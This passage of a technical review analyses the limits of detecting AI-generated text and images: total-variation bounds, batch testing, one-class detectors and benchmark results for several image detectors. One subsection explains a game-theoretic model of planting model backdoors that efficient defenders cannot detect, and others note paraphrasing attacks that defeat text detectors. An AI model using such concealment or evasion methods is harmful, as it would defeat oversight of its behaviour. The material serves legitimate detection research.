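The same inequality gives a lower bound on the overall error rate. If half of the inputs are synthetic, the error rate is $\tfrac12(\mathrm{FPR}+1-\mathrm{TPR})$, which is at least $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$.

| TV | AUROC at most | TPR at most, at 1% FPR | Error rate at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
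| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |

An error rate of zero requires a TV of 1. For essays, Schnell explains, this means that no text could come from both sources. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) derives the same minimum error for images and video, and adds that a difference in how pictures are made does not by itself guarantee any separation. If a camera and a generator produced the same pictures equally often, no detector could tell their output apart.

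### The likelihood-ratio test

A detector with access to both distributions could flag every input whose likelihood ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ exceeds 1. These are exactly the inputs that are more probable under $Q$, so the gap between TPR and FPR is as large as possible and equals TV. In the essay example, this rule flags the long essays, with a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 20%.

At other thresholds, the detector often can't reach the ceiling. To bring the FPR in the example down to 1%, it can flag one in 20 long essays at random. Its TPR is then 1.5%, while the ceiling is 11%. Similarly, if genuine and synthetic scores follow bell curves of equal width with a TV of 0.1, the TPR at an FPR of 1% is only 1.9%. The AUROC in that case is 0.57, the same as for the nearest-photograph score described earlier.

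In general, the AUROC of the likelihood-ratio test lies between $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$ and Sadasivan's bound. At a TV of 0.1, that range is 0.55 to 0.595. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues treat the upper bound as what the best detector reaches in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), but their proof establishes equality at only one threshold.

The best threshold depends on the base rate. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is synthetic, the detector makes the fewest errors by flagging inputs whose ratio exceeds $(1-\pi)/\pi$. At a base rate of 1%, that threshold is 99. Long essays have a ratio of only 1.5, so a detector that used only essay length would make the fewest errors by flagging nothing unless more than 40% of essays were AI-generated.

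### Whether better generators shrink the distance

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will become harder because more advanced language models imitate human text more closely, which lowers the total variation distance between the two. They acknowledge that this is an assumption. Nobody can compute this distance for real text, because there are too many possible texts to estimate a probability for each.

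They support this with two experiments. In one, they trained small networks on artificial sequences of three tokens, for which they could compute the TV exactly, and it fell as the networks grew. In the other, they compared text from four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with the kind of web text it was trained on. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only sequences of groups. The estimated TV again fell with model size. But merging tokens into groups can hide differences and never creates them, so even a perfect estimate of this kind gives only a lower limit on the real TV, which may not have fallen.

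GPT-2 was also trained only to predict web text. Developers train newer chatbots to give helpful answers rather than to write as people do. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that a model used to improve people's writing could have a "better (and different)" distribution than human text, so its output would remain detectable. An ordinary user's output may thus stay far from human writing even as models improve. However, an adversary can deliberately reduce the distance. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* that, under certain assumptions, repeated paraphrasing guided by samples of human writing brings the distribution of machine text ever closer to the human one.

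### What more samples add

A TV of 0.1 makes a single essay hard to judge, but Chakraborty and colleagues reply that detectors often have more than one sample from the same source. A suspected bot on Twitter may have posted thousands of times. In the example above, a human source would produce about 200 long essays in a batch of 1,000, and an AI source about 300. Chance typically moves these counts by about 13 to 14, so a detector that flags batches with more than 250 long essays is almost never wrong.

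Their proof generalises this. For any two distributions, there is an event whose probability differs by TV, and the detector counts how many of $n$ independent samples fall in it. With a threshold halfway between the two expected counts, each kind of error has a probability of at most $e^{-n\mathrm{TV}^2/2}$. If $\mathrm{TV}_n$ is the distance between batches of $n$ samples, it follows that

$$\mathrm{TV}_n\ge 1-2e^{-n\mathrm{TV}^2/2}$$

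For a TV of 0.1 and 1,000 samples, this gives 0.987. A slightly sharper bound uses the quantity $B=\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}$, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions without overlap. For a batch of independent samples, $B$ becomes $B^n$. Two standard inequalities, $1-\mathrm{TV}\le B$ and $B\le\sqrt{1-\mathrm{TV}^2}$, then give

$$\mathrm{TV}_n\ge 1-B^n\ge 1-(1-\mathrm{TV}^2)^{n/2}$$

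With the same numbers, 1,000 independent samples guarantee a batch TV of at least 0.993, so the AUROC of the best batch test also exceeds 0.99. The number of samples needed for a given guarantee grows with $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$, where TV is the per-sample value, so halving the per-sample TV quadruples the number needed.

Sometimes far fewer samples are enough. Suppose one in ten synthetic texts contains a leftover chatbot phrase that no person would write, and the rest match human writing exactly. The total variation distance (TV) between single human and synthetic texts is then 0.1, and a batch of 44 synthetic texts has a 99% chance of containing such a phrase, so the TV between batches is 0.99. If the only difference is instead a word that occurs in 45% of human texts and 55% of synthetic ones, the TV between single texts is still 0.1, but a TV of 0.99 between batches requires about 660 texts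 in each.

The TV of a batch therefore cannot be calculated from the TV of a single sample alone. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) proves that the gap between upper and lower bounds based only on single-sample distances must grow with $\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case. The Hellinger distance, whose square is $1-B$, is a better guide, and *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) describes it as the classical measure of how many samples a test needs. $B$ is 0.949 in the leftover-phrase case and 0.995 in the common-word case.

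Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a simple classifier on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. Its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. If the scores were normally distributed, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so some of the gain probably comes from how they built the pairs or trained the classifier.

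In another experiment, they estimated the AUROC of the best possible detector from the frequencies of word sequences. The estimate rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. But most six-word sequences occur only once in a collection of 500 passages, so two collections of human writing would also share few of them. The estimate may therefore rise with sequence length even when there is no difference to detect.

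### Few, dependent or mixed samples

Sadasivan and colleagues answer that large batches of independent samples are often unavailable. A teacher, for example, cannot ask a student to write the same assignment many times. Sentences within one essay are a poor substitute for separate essays because they share an author and topic.

Even weak dependence between scores greatly reduces the benefit of averaging them. In the earlier calculation, averaging independent scores over batches of 100 images raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.96. If every pair of scores in a batch has a correlation of 0.1, averaging does not remove the variation they share. The AUROC for 100 images is then only 0.70, and no batch size raises it above about 0.71.

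Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to text in which sentences on the same topic depend on each other, and conclude that detection remains possible for any total variation distance (TV) above zero. But their condition for how many sentences are needed includes a sum of the dependence over the whole text, and that sum grows with the number of sentences. Their dependence parameter runs from 0 (independent sentences) to 1 (each sentence's expected value follows entirely from the earlier ones). With topics of ten sentences and a TV of 0.1 per sentence, the proof gives no guarantee at any length once this parameter exceeds about 0.06. Detection could still succeed, because their model treats different topics as independent, but proving that would require a different argument.

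Detection is even harder when a batch mixes genuine and synthetic samples. If each sample has only a probability $w$ of being synthetic, the TV per sample drops to $w\cdot\mathrm{TV}$, and the required number of samples grows by a factor of $1/w^2$. At a TV of 0.1, 917 posts guarantee a batch TV of 0.99 if all of them are synthetic, but about 92,000 are needed if an AI model writes only one post in ten.

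All these calculations also assume one fixed pair of distributions. Schnell objects that neither human writing nor AI text has a single distribution. For example, a schoolchild in an exam writes differently from a novelist revising a draft. A detector for general use has to work for every plausible pair, including the closest one. Good separation on one pair is weak evidence of good separation on the others, and the resulting errors can fall on particular groups of writers.

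### Detectors fitted to genuine data alone

If two distributions differ, some event is more likely under one than the other, and a detector can count how often it occurs. Finding that event takes information about both distributions, which the defender can sometimes get. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that the maker of a text detector can query AI systems and study what they write.

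*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (Bai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for images. It hides part of an image, has the suspected generator fill it in, and attributes the image to that generator if the result closely matches the original. If the generator cannot fill in masked images, the method uses a substitute fine-tuned on fewer than 1,000 of its images. The paper also proves that the average gap in the underlying score is at most a constant times the total variation (TV) distance between generated and real completions, so the gap vanishes as the two distributions converge. However, the method needs a suspected generator to test, which an adversary with a private generator does not provide.

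A one-class detector has only $p(x)$, so it relies on an implicit assumption about $q(x)$, which can be correct. To show that their AUROC bound is attainable, Sadasivan and colleagues construct a synthetic source that replaces the most probable human texts with texts that no human would write and otherwise matches human writing. Against this source, scoring by low human density is the best possible test, even though it uses no synthetic examples.

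The same score can be useless against another source. Suppose genuine inputs are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the adversary always sends 0.5. A genuine input has probability 0 of being exactly 0.5, so TV is 1 and a perfect detector exists. But a one-class detector has no basis for singling out 0.5, because the genuine density is the same everywhere between 0 and 1. A detector that flags the outer 5% of the range misses all of the adversary's inputs. A batch test can catch the adversary with just two inputs, because two genuine numbers almost never coincide.

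The adversary can do better by drawing numbers at random from the middle half of the interval. TV is then 0.5, and the general bound allows a TPR of 51% at an FPR of 1%. But a detector that judges inputs one at a time cannot exceed 2%, even if designed for this adversary, because no value is more than twice as probable under the synthetic distribution as under the genuine one. Ten inputs together are enough to reveal the difference, because all ten always fall in the middle half if they are synthetic, but only about once in 1,000 batches if they are genuine.

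The same reasoning applies whenever the adversary needs inputs with a property that many genuine inputs have. If a share $r$ of genuine inputs has the property and the adversary can imitate that group perfectly, then TPR is at most $\mathrm{FPR}/r$ for any detector that scores inputs one at a time. For example, if half of the real respondents to a survey support a policy, someone faking responses in favour of it could copy the answers of real supporters. Each fake respondent would be nearly impossible to pick out, but the sample would contain too many supporters.

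### Fooling every detector or only one

To fool every detector of single inputs, an adversary needs $\mathrm{TPR}=\mathrm{FPR}$ for every possible set of flagged inputs, so $Q$ must equal $P$. To fool every batch test as well, the adversary must also make the inputs independent of each other, as genuine inputs are. An adversary facing one fixed detector needs to meet neither condition, as the example of the adversary who always sent 0.5 shows.

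Every detector of single inputs will therefore do badly when the TV is low, but a high TV proves only that a good detector exists. For example, house numbers look nothing like photographs of animals and vehicles, so the TV between them must be close to 1, yet density scoring ranked them the wrong way round.

A successful attack on one detector is weak evidence of a low TV. Sadasivan and colleagues report that paraphrasing cut the AUROC of DetectGPT, a detector based on a language model's probabilities, from 0.965 to 0.252. The paraphrased texts thus tended to look less suspicious than human ones, so reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.748. By the paper's bound, that requires a TV of at least 0.29, a difference that another detector could have used.

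A defender can keep the detector secret or change it, so that the adversary has to guess where the acceptance region is. How well this works depends on how similar different detectors' acceptance regions are.

### What a detector can compute

A high TV is also of little use if nobody can compute the distinguishing event. Language models choose their words with a pseudorandom number generator, which starts from a short number called a seed. Each seed yields one text for a given prompt, so the model can produce only a limited set of texts, and a person is very unlikely to write any of them. Strictly speaking, this makes the TV between human and machine text almost 1, an objection that Sadasivan and colleagues discuss. A detector could exploit this by trying every seed, but that would take far too long.

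They therefore define a computational version of TV, which counts only events that a program can recognise in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. With a good pseudorandom generator, this distance is at most negligibly larger than the TV for truly random choices, so their AUROC bound still holds for practical detectors.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a detection problem in which computing time makes all the difference. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret input, the trigger. Their detector receives a model and one input, and must decide at evaluation time whether the input is a trigger. They describe this as a game between an attacker and a defender, with models that answer 0 or 1:

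1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a given class.
2. A trigger $x^*$ is a random draw from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on $x^*$ and may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and an ordinary random input or $f^*$ and the trigger, and has to tell which.

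The trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so the TV between them is 0 and a detector can't distinguish them from the input alone. Any evidence must come from how the input relates to the function. The defender needs the trigger to be drawn at random, because an attacker who saw it before choosing $f$ could choose an original function that already had an exception at that point and then move the exception elsewhere. Whether the input was the trigger or an ordinary one, the defender would then see a function with one random exception and an unrelated input.

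Without limits on computing time, the result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions that output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off can give 1 to the lower of two points and 0 to the higher. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is about $1-c\cdot\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon$ for a constant $c$, and never below one half. Detection is therefore nearly certain if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}$.

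The defender collects the function's outputs on random inputs, uses them to predict what it should output on the suspicious input, and compares this prediction with the actual output. A backdoored function differs from the original on so few inputs that a modest sample will usually miss them, so the prediction follows the original function. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote removes most of the remaining errors. With a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the proof gives a failure rate of about 0.15%.

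Detection fails if the class of functions is too flexible. When functions in the class can label a set of 100 points in every possible way, the attacker can use only those points as inputs and change the answer on one of them. Every pattern of answers is then equally plausible, so the detector cannot use the other 99 answers to spot the changed one.

The optimal prediction method takes exponential time. The defence runs in polynomial time if some polynomial-time method can learn the class, but rich classes may have no such method. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under two cryptographic assumptions, there is no efficient defence for polynomial-size circuits, which are networks of logic gates whose size grows no faster than some power of the input length. The first assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that programs can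 be obfuscated efficiently so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

In the proof, the original function is an obfuscated program whose outputs look random to any efficient observer. The attacker changes its output on the trigger and obfuscates the result. A polynomial-time defender then does essentially no better than chance, because the random-looking outputs on other inputs don't help predict the correct one, and obfuscation hides the change in the code. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the VC dimension of such circuits grows only polynomially while the backdoor affects one input in $2^n$, where $n$ is the input length in bits.

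Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Such proofs concern models built to defeat detection, so they do not show that the backdoors or harmful prompts found in practice are equally well hidden.

For simpler models, detection can take very little computation. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a leaf far down the tree. If inputs are uniformly random, the chance of reaching a particular leaf after 30 questions is $2^{-30}$, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million reaches a leaf that deep. Christiano and colleagues therefore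 use the leaf's depth as an anomaly score and flag inputs that reach leaves beyond a certain depth, which takes no longer than evaluating the tree once.

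## Finding generated images by modelling real ones

A detector fitted only to genuine data depends on an assumption about how synthetic inputs will differ from that data. For images, this assumption is usually poor, and the more successful methods add some information about which differences to look for. Classifiers trained on known fakes have very specific information about these differences but rely on it too much.

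### The sink class

F3Net, which did no better than guessing on five unfamiliar generators, had learned to detect the traces that Stable Diffusion 1.4 leaves in images. Such a classifier need not learn anything about photographs. It labels any image without those traces as real, including images from other generators. *SimLBR* (Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "sink class" for the class into which a detector puts everything it does not recognise.

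Errors on a test set called Chameleon fit this account. Its generated images are ones that people had mistaken for photographs. Dhakal and colleagues list ten earlier detectors trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Nine of them caught at most about 20% of Chameleon's generated images but accepted at least 93% of its real ones. Detectors that were merely guessing would have made errors on both sides. (The tenth, UnivFD, caught 75% of the fakes but accepted only 41% of the real images.)

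A one-class detector instead draws a tight boundary around real photographs and labels everything outside it fake. Maiano, Casadei and Amerini (2026), in *Enhancing abnormality identification*, keep the ordinary classifier and add a second detector that flags images from generators absent from the training data. These flags can show when the classifier needs retraining, but they don't establish whether a flagged image is real.

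### Altered photographs as stand-ins for fakes

*CLIP-Flow* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first tested ten existing anomaly detectors, trained only on photographs, on 19 sets of generated or manipulated images. It scored them by average precision, the share of flagged images that are fake, averaged over thresholds. Guessing scores about 50% if half of the images are fake, and most of the detectors stayed close to that. The best, DRAEM, reached 64%, probably because it trains on artificial anomalies that it makes itself.

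CLIP-Flow also makes its own anomalies, in the following steps:

1. A program splits a photograph into its spatial frequencies, sets some of them to zero at random, and converts the result back into an image. This "proxy image" stands in for a fake.
2. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, turns photographs and proxy images into embeddings. A further layer shortens each embedding to 128 numbers, and the program rescales it to length 1.
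3. A normalizing flow learns a density $p_\theta$ for these vectors. Training raises the density of the $N$ photographs $z_n$ and lowers that of the $M$ proxy images $z'_m$ by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(z_n)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p_\theta(z'_m)$$

4. The anomaly score of a new image is $-\log p_\theta(z)$ divided by the number of dimensions. Yuan and colleagues set the threshold with unused photographs and with photographs altered by a different frequency mask, so the method needs no generated images at any stage.

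They trained the flow with both terms of the objective and with each term alone:

| Training images | Average precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 54.2% | 52.9% |
| Proxy images only | 93.9% | 84.9% |
| Both | 95.6% | 87.3% |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that photographs alone did not suffice because they are too diverse and because they gave the detector no indication of which anomalies to detect. The photographs-only model reached 93% on StarGAN but only about 35% on GLIDE. A figure that far below 50% means the model tended to score GLIDE's images as more typical than photographs, much as density models assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers. CLIP embeddings mainly describe what a picture shows, and a generated picture may well show something more conventional than a photograph.

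The model trained only on proxy images never saw an unaltered photograph, so it cannot have learned the distribution of real images. It learned how missing frequencies change a CLIP embedding, and many generators apparently change embeddings in a similar way. The choice of alteration therefore matters. When Yuan and colleagues trained on photographs and altered copies of them, average precision was 76% with smoothing, 87% with added noise and 93% with shifted colours. They compared these alterations on the same test sets they used for the final result of 95.6%, so that figure may be slightly too high. In a separate test on four other generators, the proxy-only model still averaged 93%, against 74% for UnivFD, which also uses CLIP embeddings but was trained on fakes.

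### Blending a little of the fake into the real

SimLBR takes its hint from actual fakes. The vision network DINOv3 computes the embedding $r$ of a photograph and the embedding $f$ of a generated image. The program then mixes them:

$$z=\alpha r+(1-\alpha)f,\qquad \alpha\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0.5,\,0.8)$$

The fake makes up between 20% and 50% of each blend, and every blend is labelled "fake". A small network learns to separate these blends from the embeddings of untouched photographs. Because some blends are only 20% fake, the network has to place its boundary close to the photographs. If the share of fake were much smaller, the two classes would be nearly identical and training would fail.

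SimLBR trains on fakes from one generator, so it is not a pure anomaly detector. Dhakal and colleagues think a pure one cannot work well here, because the embeddings of realistic fakes often lie close to those of photographs. To test this, they trained a one-class SVM on the DINOv3 embeddings of real images and tuned its main setting. It did substantially worse than SimLBR on both benchmarks they tried.

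They trained the same network with and without blending to isolate its effect, and grouped the test generators by type. Diffusion models make an image by removing noise step by step. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type, train an image generator against a second network that tries to detect its output.

| Benchmark and training generator | Test generators | Without blending | With blending |
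|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Similar (diffusion) | 94.37% | 95.47% |
| GenImage, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Unlike (GAN) | 77.70% | 88.00% |
| AIGC, ProGAN | Similar (GANs) | 85.58% | 91.50% |
| AIGC, ProGAN | Unlike (diffusion) | 73.26% | 85.98% |

Blending helped most on dissimilar generators, as would be expected if it tightens the boundary around photographs. The AIGC figure is better evidence than the GenImage figure because it covers several diffusion models, while the GenImage figure comes from a single generator, BigGAN.

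On Chameleon, SimLBR reached an accuracy of 84.3% after training on ProGAN and 85.6% after training on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 58.9% and 62.6% for the best earlier detectors. Blending explains the first gain, because the same network scored only 59.7% without it. The second gain probably came from the DINOv3 embeddings, since the network trained on Stable Diffusion scored slightly higher without blending, at 87.8%. Blending also brought no overall gain with embeddings from the older DINOv2, where average accuracy went from 68.9% to 68.5%. Dhakal and colleagues suspect that mixtures of embeddings are less meaningful in weaker networks, but they did not test this.

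The version trained on Stable Diffusion caught 93% of Chameleon's fakes and wrongly flagged 20% of its real images. At those rates, if 1% of incoming images were generated, fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct.

### Comparing an image with its real neighbours

Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024), in *Forte*, fit their detector to real images alone and get better results than most such attempts. They compute embeddings with three different networks and describe how each test image sits among a set of real reference images, using four statistics:

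- whether the test image is closer to some reference image than that image's own $k$-th nearest neighbour is
- for how many reference images this holds
- how many reference images are closer to the test image than its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the test batch
- whether any reference image is that close

A density model then learns which values are normal by comparing real images with other real images.

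In one test, Stable Diffusion 2.0 reworked real photographs of golden retrievers. Forte's AUROC rose from 0.68 with the lightest changes to 0.98 when the generator could change the whole image. A density model fitted directly to CLIP embeddings stayed at about 0.6 throughout. But pictures of a single dog breed vary much less than photographs in general, which probably made the task easier.

The last two statistics depend on the other images in the test batch, so Forte is partly a distribution-shift detector, as Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge. It also reacts to differences that have nothing to do with generation. It separated ordinary photographs from artificially corrupted ones, such as blurred or noisy images, with an AUROC of 0.82, and it distinguished one medical study's knee scans from another's almost perfectly. This sensitivity can help a hospital check whether its scans differ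 from a model's training data, but it produces false alarms in a search for fakes.

### Reconstructions and noised copies

Some tests need no training at all. AEROBLADE uses the autoencoder inside many image generators, which consists of an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ that compresses an image and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ that expands it again. Such a generator works on the compressed form and produces its final image with the decoder. As Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, explain, the autoencoder can therefore reproduce the generator's own images more accurately than others. The test computes

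$$\Delta(x)=d\bigl(x,\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x))\bigr)$$

where $d$ measures how different two images look, and treats a small $\Delta$ as suspicious. The score thus measures closeness to what one generator can produce, and a fake from an unrelated generator may pass. Plain backgrounds are easy to reconstruct whatever their origin, so a later test called HFI subtracts the error for a blurred copy of the image. Another, RDD, also compares the image with a rotated copy.

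RIGID adds faint random noise to an image and measures how far the image's embedding moves. It assumes that the embeddings of photographs move less than those of generated images. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a variant that adds noise in a limited frequency band to each patch of the image.

Zhou and Wang tested versions of AEROBLADE and RIGID on the same 1,500 images they used to test their nearest-photograph score. Both did better than that score, but the results depended on details that papers often leave to an appendix. Changing the network that computes $d$ raised the reconstruction test's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.83. Cropping images at their original resolution instead of resizing them first lowered it from 0.91 to 0.53 on BigGAN but raised it from 0.83 to 0.99 on Midjourney.

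A more basic problem with the noise test is that a small movement can indicate either a photograph or a fake, depending on the noise level and the generator, and someone facing an unknown generator cannot check which applies. At a noise level of 0.05 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), the test's AUROC on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 0.41, because those images moved less than photographs, and at 0.3 it fell to 0.15. At 0.01 the AUROC was above 0.5 for all seven generators, although only just for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

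File formats can distort such comparisons too. In Zhou and Wang's benchmark, the photographs had been JPEG-compressed but the fakes had not. One version of the reconstruction test appeared to improve when they compressed all the images heavily. After they gave every image the same initial compression, the improvement halved, and almost all of what remained came from BigGAN.

In *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran AEROBLADE and RIGID on four benchmarks and found average accuracies of 60% and 68%. Their own method extracts the noise from each image in a batch and sorts the batch into two clusters, using ten real images to mark where the real cluster should be. It reached 97.5% on GenImage but 68.1% on Chameleon. The method always produces two clusters, so it would label some images as fake even in a batch of only photographs.

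### Looking below the content

A picture's content can mislead a detector. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* illustrates this with a classifier trained on real cats and generated dogs. The classifier performed much worse on real dogs and generated cats, because it had largely learned to tell cats from dogs.

The method divides an image into 49 patches and embeds each one. A small network, trained on both real and generated images, maps these embeddings to shorter vectors that should carry less information about content. The score is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the test image and a set of real reference images. With a single test image, two of the three averages in the MMD are the same for every image tested, so the score ranks images only by their average similarity to the references.

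Keeping the patches separate matters because averaging over the whole picture dilutes a fault that appears in only a few of them. Using separate patches instead of averaged embeddings raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.93 for an ordinary classifier and from 0.87 to 0.96 for MMD. The comparison with real images helped only after the network had learned from real and generated examples which features to compare.

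Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution AI-Generated Image Detection with Zero-Phase Deconvolution for Residual Whitening*, consider real images too diverse to model and instead try to make different generators' images look more alike. They subtract a denoised copy from each image, leaving a residual that is mostly noise. Neighbouring pixels in the residual are correlated in ways that differ between generators, so they whiten it with a filter that removes most of these correlations. A classifier trained on one generator's whitened residuals was on average 12.6 percentage points more accurate on other generators than one trained on the original images. Training on unwhitened residuals improved accuracy by only 3.7 points.

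Whitening moved images from most of the nine generators closer together, while the photographs stayed separate from them. But images from Adobe Firefly and GLIDE became outliers, and accuracy on them remained poor. All the photographs came from one collection, so the experiment does not show that photographs from other sources would also stay separate from generated images.

### Misplaced thresholds

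A detector can rank images well and still misclassify them because its threshold is in the wrong place. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, found this in many classifiers trained on known fakes. Such a classifier outputs a number $f(x)$ and classifies the image as fake if $f(x)>0$. Images from a new generator often score lower than the training fakes but still higher than photographs, so many fall below zero. The paper's remedy is to flag images with $f(x)>\alpha$, choosing $\alpha$ using about 100 images from the new source. If these are labelled, the method picks the value with the fewest estimated errors. Otherwise, it looks for a value that divides the scores into two balanced groups.

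On GenImage, choosing a new threshold raised the average accuracy of a detector called RINE from 81.8% to 97.9% with labels and 97.6% without. On images from GLIDE, its accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, so its scores had already separated real from generated images almost perfectly. A badly placed threshold may also explain some other accuracies near 50% on unseen generators. But a new threshold cannot improve how well the scores separate the images. CNNSpot, an older detector, stayed at about 50% on BigGAN with labels and fell to 38% without them.

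Yang and colleagues justify a single shift by assuming that every image from the new generator is more probable under that generator than under the old one, by the same factor. Taken literally, this would mean that the new generator's images are a subset of the old one's, whereas the term "unseen generator" suggests that it produces images the old one doesn't. The case for the method therefore rests on its results, which come from benchmarks with equal numbers of real and generated images. If only 1% of images were generated, a sample of 100 would contain about one fake, so there would be no second group of scores to find.

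### Compression and blur

Images often lose quality when shared online, so researchers also test detectors on compressed and blurred copies. Dhakal and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over 16 generators. Lower JPEG quality means heavier compression, and the blur is the strongest they tried.

| Detector | Unaltered | JPEG quality 95 | JPEG quality 50 | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
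| SimLBR | 88.40% | 86.04% | 73.48% | 86.30% |
| AIDE | 92.77% | 75.54% | 69.60% | 79.86% |
| UnivFD | 78.43% | 74.10% | 68.68% | 61.18% |

AIDE is the most accurate on unaltered images but loses 17 points at the lightest compression, which suggests that it relies on fine detail. Part of that loss comes from the threshold, since Yang and colleagues recovered about 15 points for AIDE at JPEG quality 90 by adjusting it. SimLBR's accuracy falls more slowly, although it was trained without compressed or blurred images. By quality 50, its lead over AIDE has shrunk to about four points.

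Dhakal and colleagues describe these results as robustness to "adversarial inputs", but their test involves no adversary. Every image gets the same compression or blur, whether or not that helps it pass. An adaptive attacker would keep only the changes that help. Researchers usually check reconstruction tests only against ordinary loss of image quality. Demchenko and colleagues found that these tests lose much of their performance against fakes made specifically to pass them.

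## Finding machine-written text by treating human writing as the outlier

Anomaly detectors for images usually model photographs and flag what differs from them. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) do the opposite for text in *Human Texts Are Outliers*. They fit a one-class detector to machine-written text and classify anything far from it as human. They argue that human writing varies too much between authors, genres and subjects for any sample to cover, while machine-written text is more uniform. Machine-written text that is unusual enough will therefore also be classified as human.

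### How far apart the texts lie

Zeng and colleagues support this with average cosine distances between text embeddings, which run from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). They used two benchmarks. DeepFake, despite its name, contains only text, some of it from 27 language models. RAID-Text, which Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RAID*, also includes texts with edits meant to evade detectors. (Its own name is just RAID, which an unrelated image benchmark shares.)

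| Average distance | DeepFake | RAID-Text, with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Between machine texts | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Between human texts | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Between human and machine texts | 1.60 | 0.79 |

Machine texts are closer together than human texts on both benchmarks. But the DeepFake figures imply that the average human and machine embeddings point in almost exactly opposite directions. That would be unlikely unless the encoder had already learned to separate the two, so the distances probably reflect the encoder's training as well as the texts.

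On RAID-Text, human texts are farther from each other than from machine texts. This suggests that the machine cluster lies within the spread of human writing. Human writing that falls inside the cluster will look machine-written, however compact the cluster is.

### The theorem about two-class classifiers

Zeng and colleagues also prove that a classifier trained on both kinds of text can do well in training and badly afterwards. Let $P_H$ be the distribution of human texts in the training set and $\hat P_H$ the distribution in the world. Their proof uses the divergence

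$$D=\int\frac{\hat P_H(x)^2}{P_H(x)}\,dx-1$$

which is large when some kinds of writing are common in the world but rare in the training set. The proof constructs a classifier whose predictions are worst for exactly those kinds. If its loss on the training distribution exceeds the minimum by a small amount $\Delta$, its loss in the world exceeds the minimum by at least $q_H(D+1)\Delta$, where $q_H$ is the share of texts that people wrote. For example, suppose one genre makes up half of all human writing but 1% of the human training texts. Then $D+1$ is about 25, and if half of all texts are human, the excess loss is at least 12 times larger in the world than in training.

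The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but training may not produce it. The theorem also concerns cross-entropy loss, which penalises misplaced confidence even when the classification is right, so it does not directly bound the error rate, although Zeng and colleagues suggest that it does. The proof works just as well with human and machine text swapped, so it gives no reason to model one rather than the other. The choice depends on which of them the training data cover better.

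### Human examples in the training

The detector starts with an encoder such as RoBERTa, a language model that turns each text into an embedding. Zeng and colleagues then train it in one of three ways:

- The Deep SVDD version pulls machine-written texts towards a fixed centre, and a new text counts as human if it lies far enough away.
- The HRN version trains a one-class classifier for each family of language models, with a penalty for reacting too sharply to small changes in the input, and averages their scores.
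- The energy version learns to tell which language model wrote a machine text. It also pushes the energy of machine texts below one level and that of human texts above another.

All three versions add a contrastive term. For a text with embedding $q$, it is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\bar S^{+}/\tau}}{e^{\bar S^{+}/\tau}+\sum_{z\in Z^-}e^{S(q,z)/\tau}}$$

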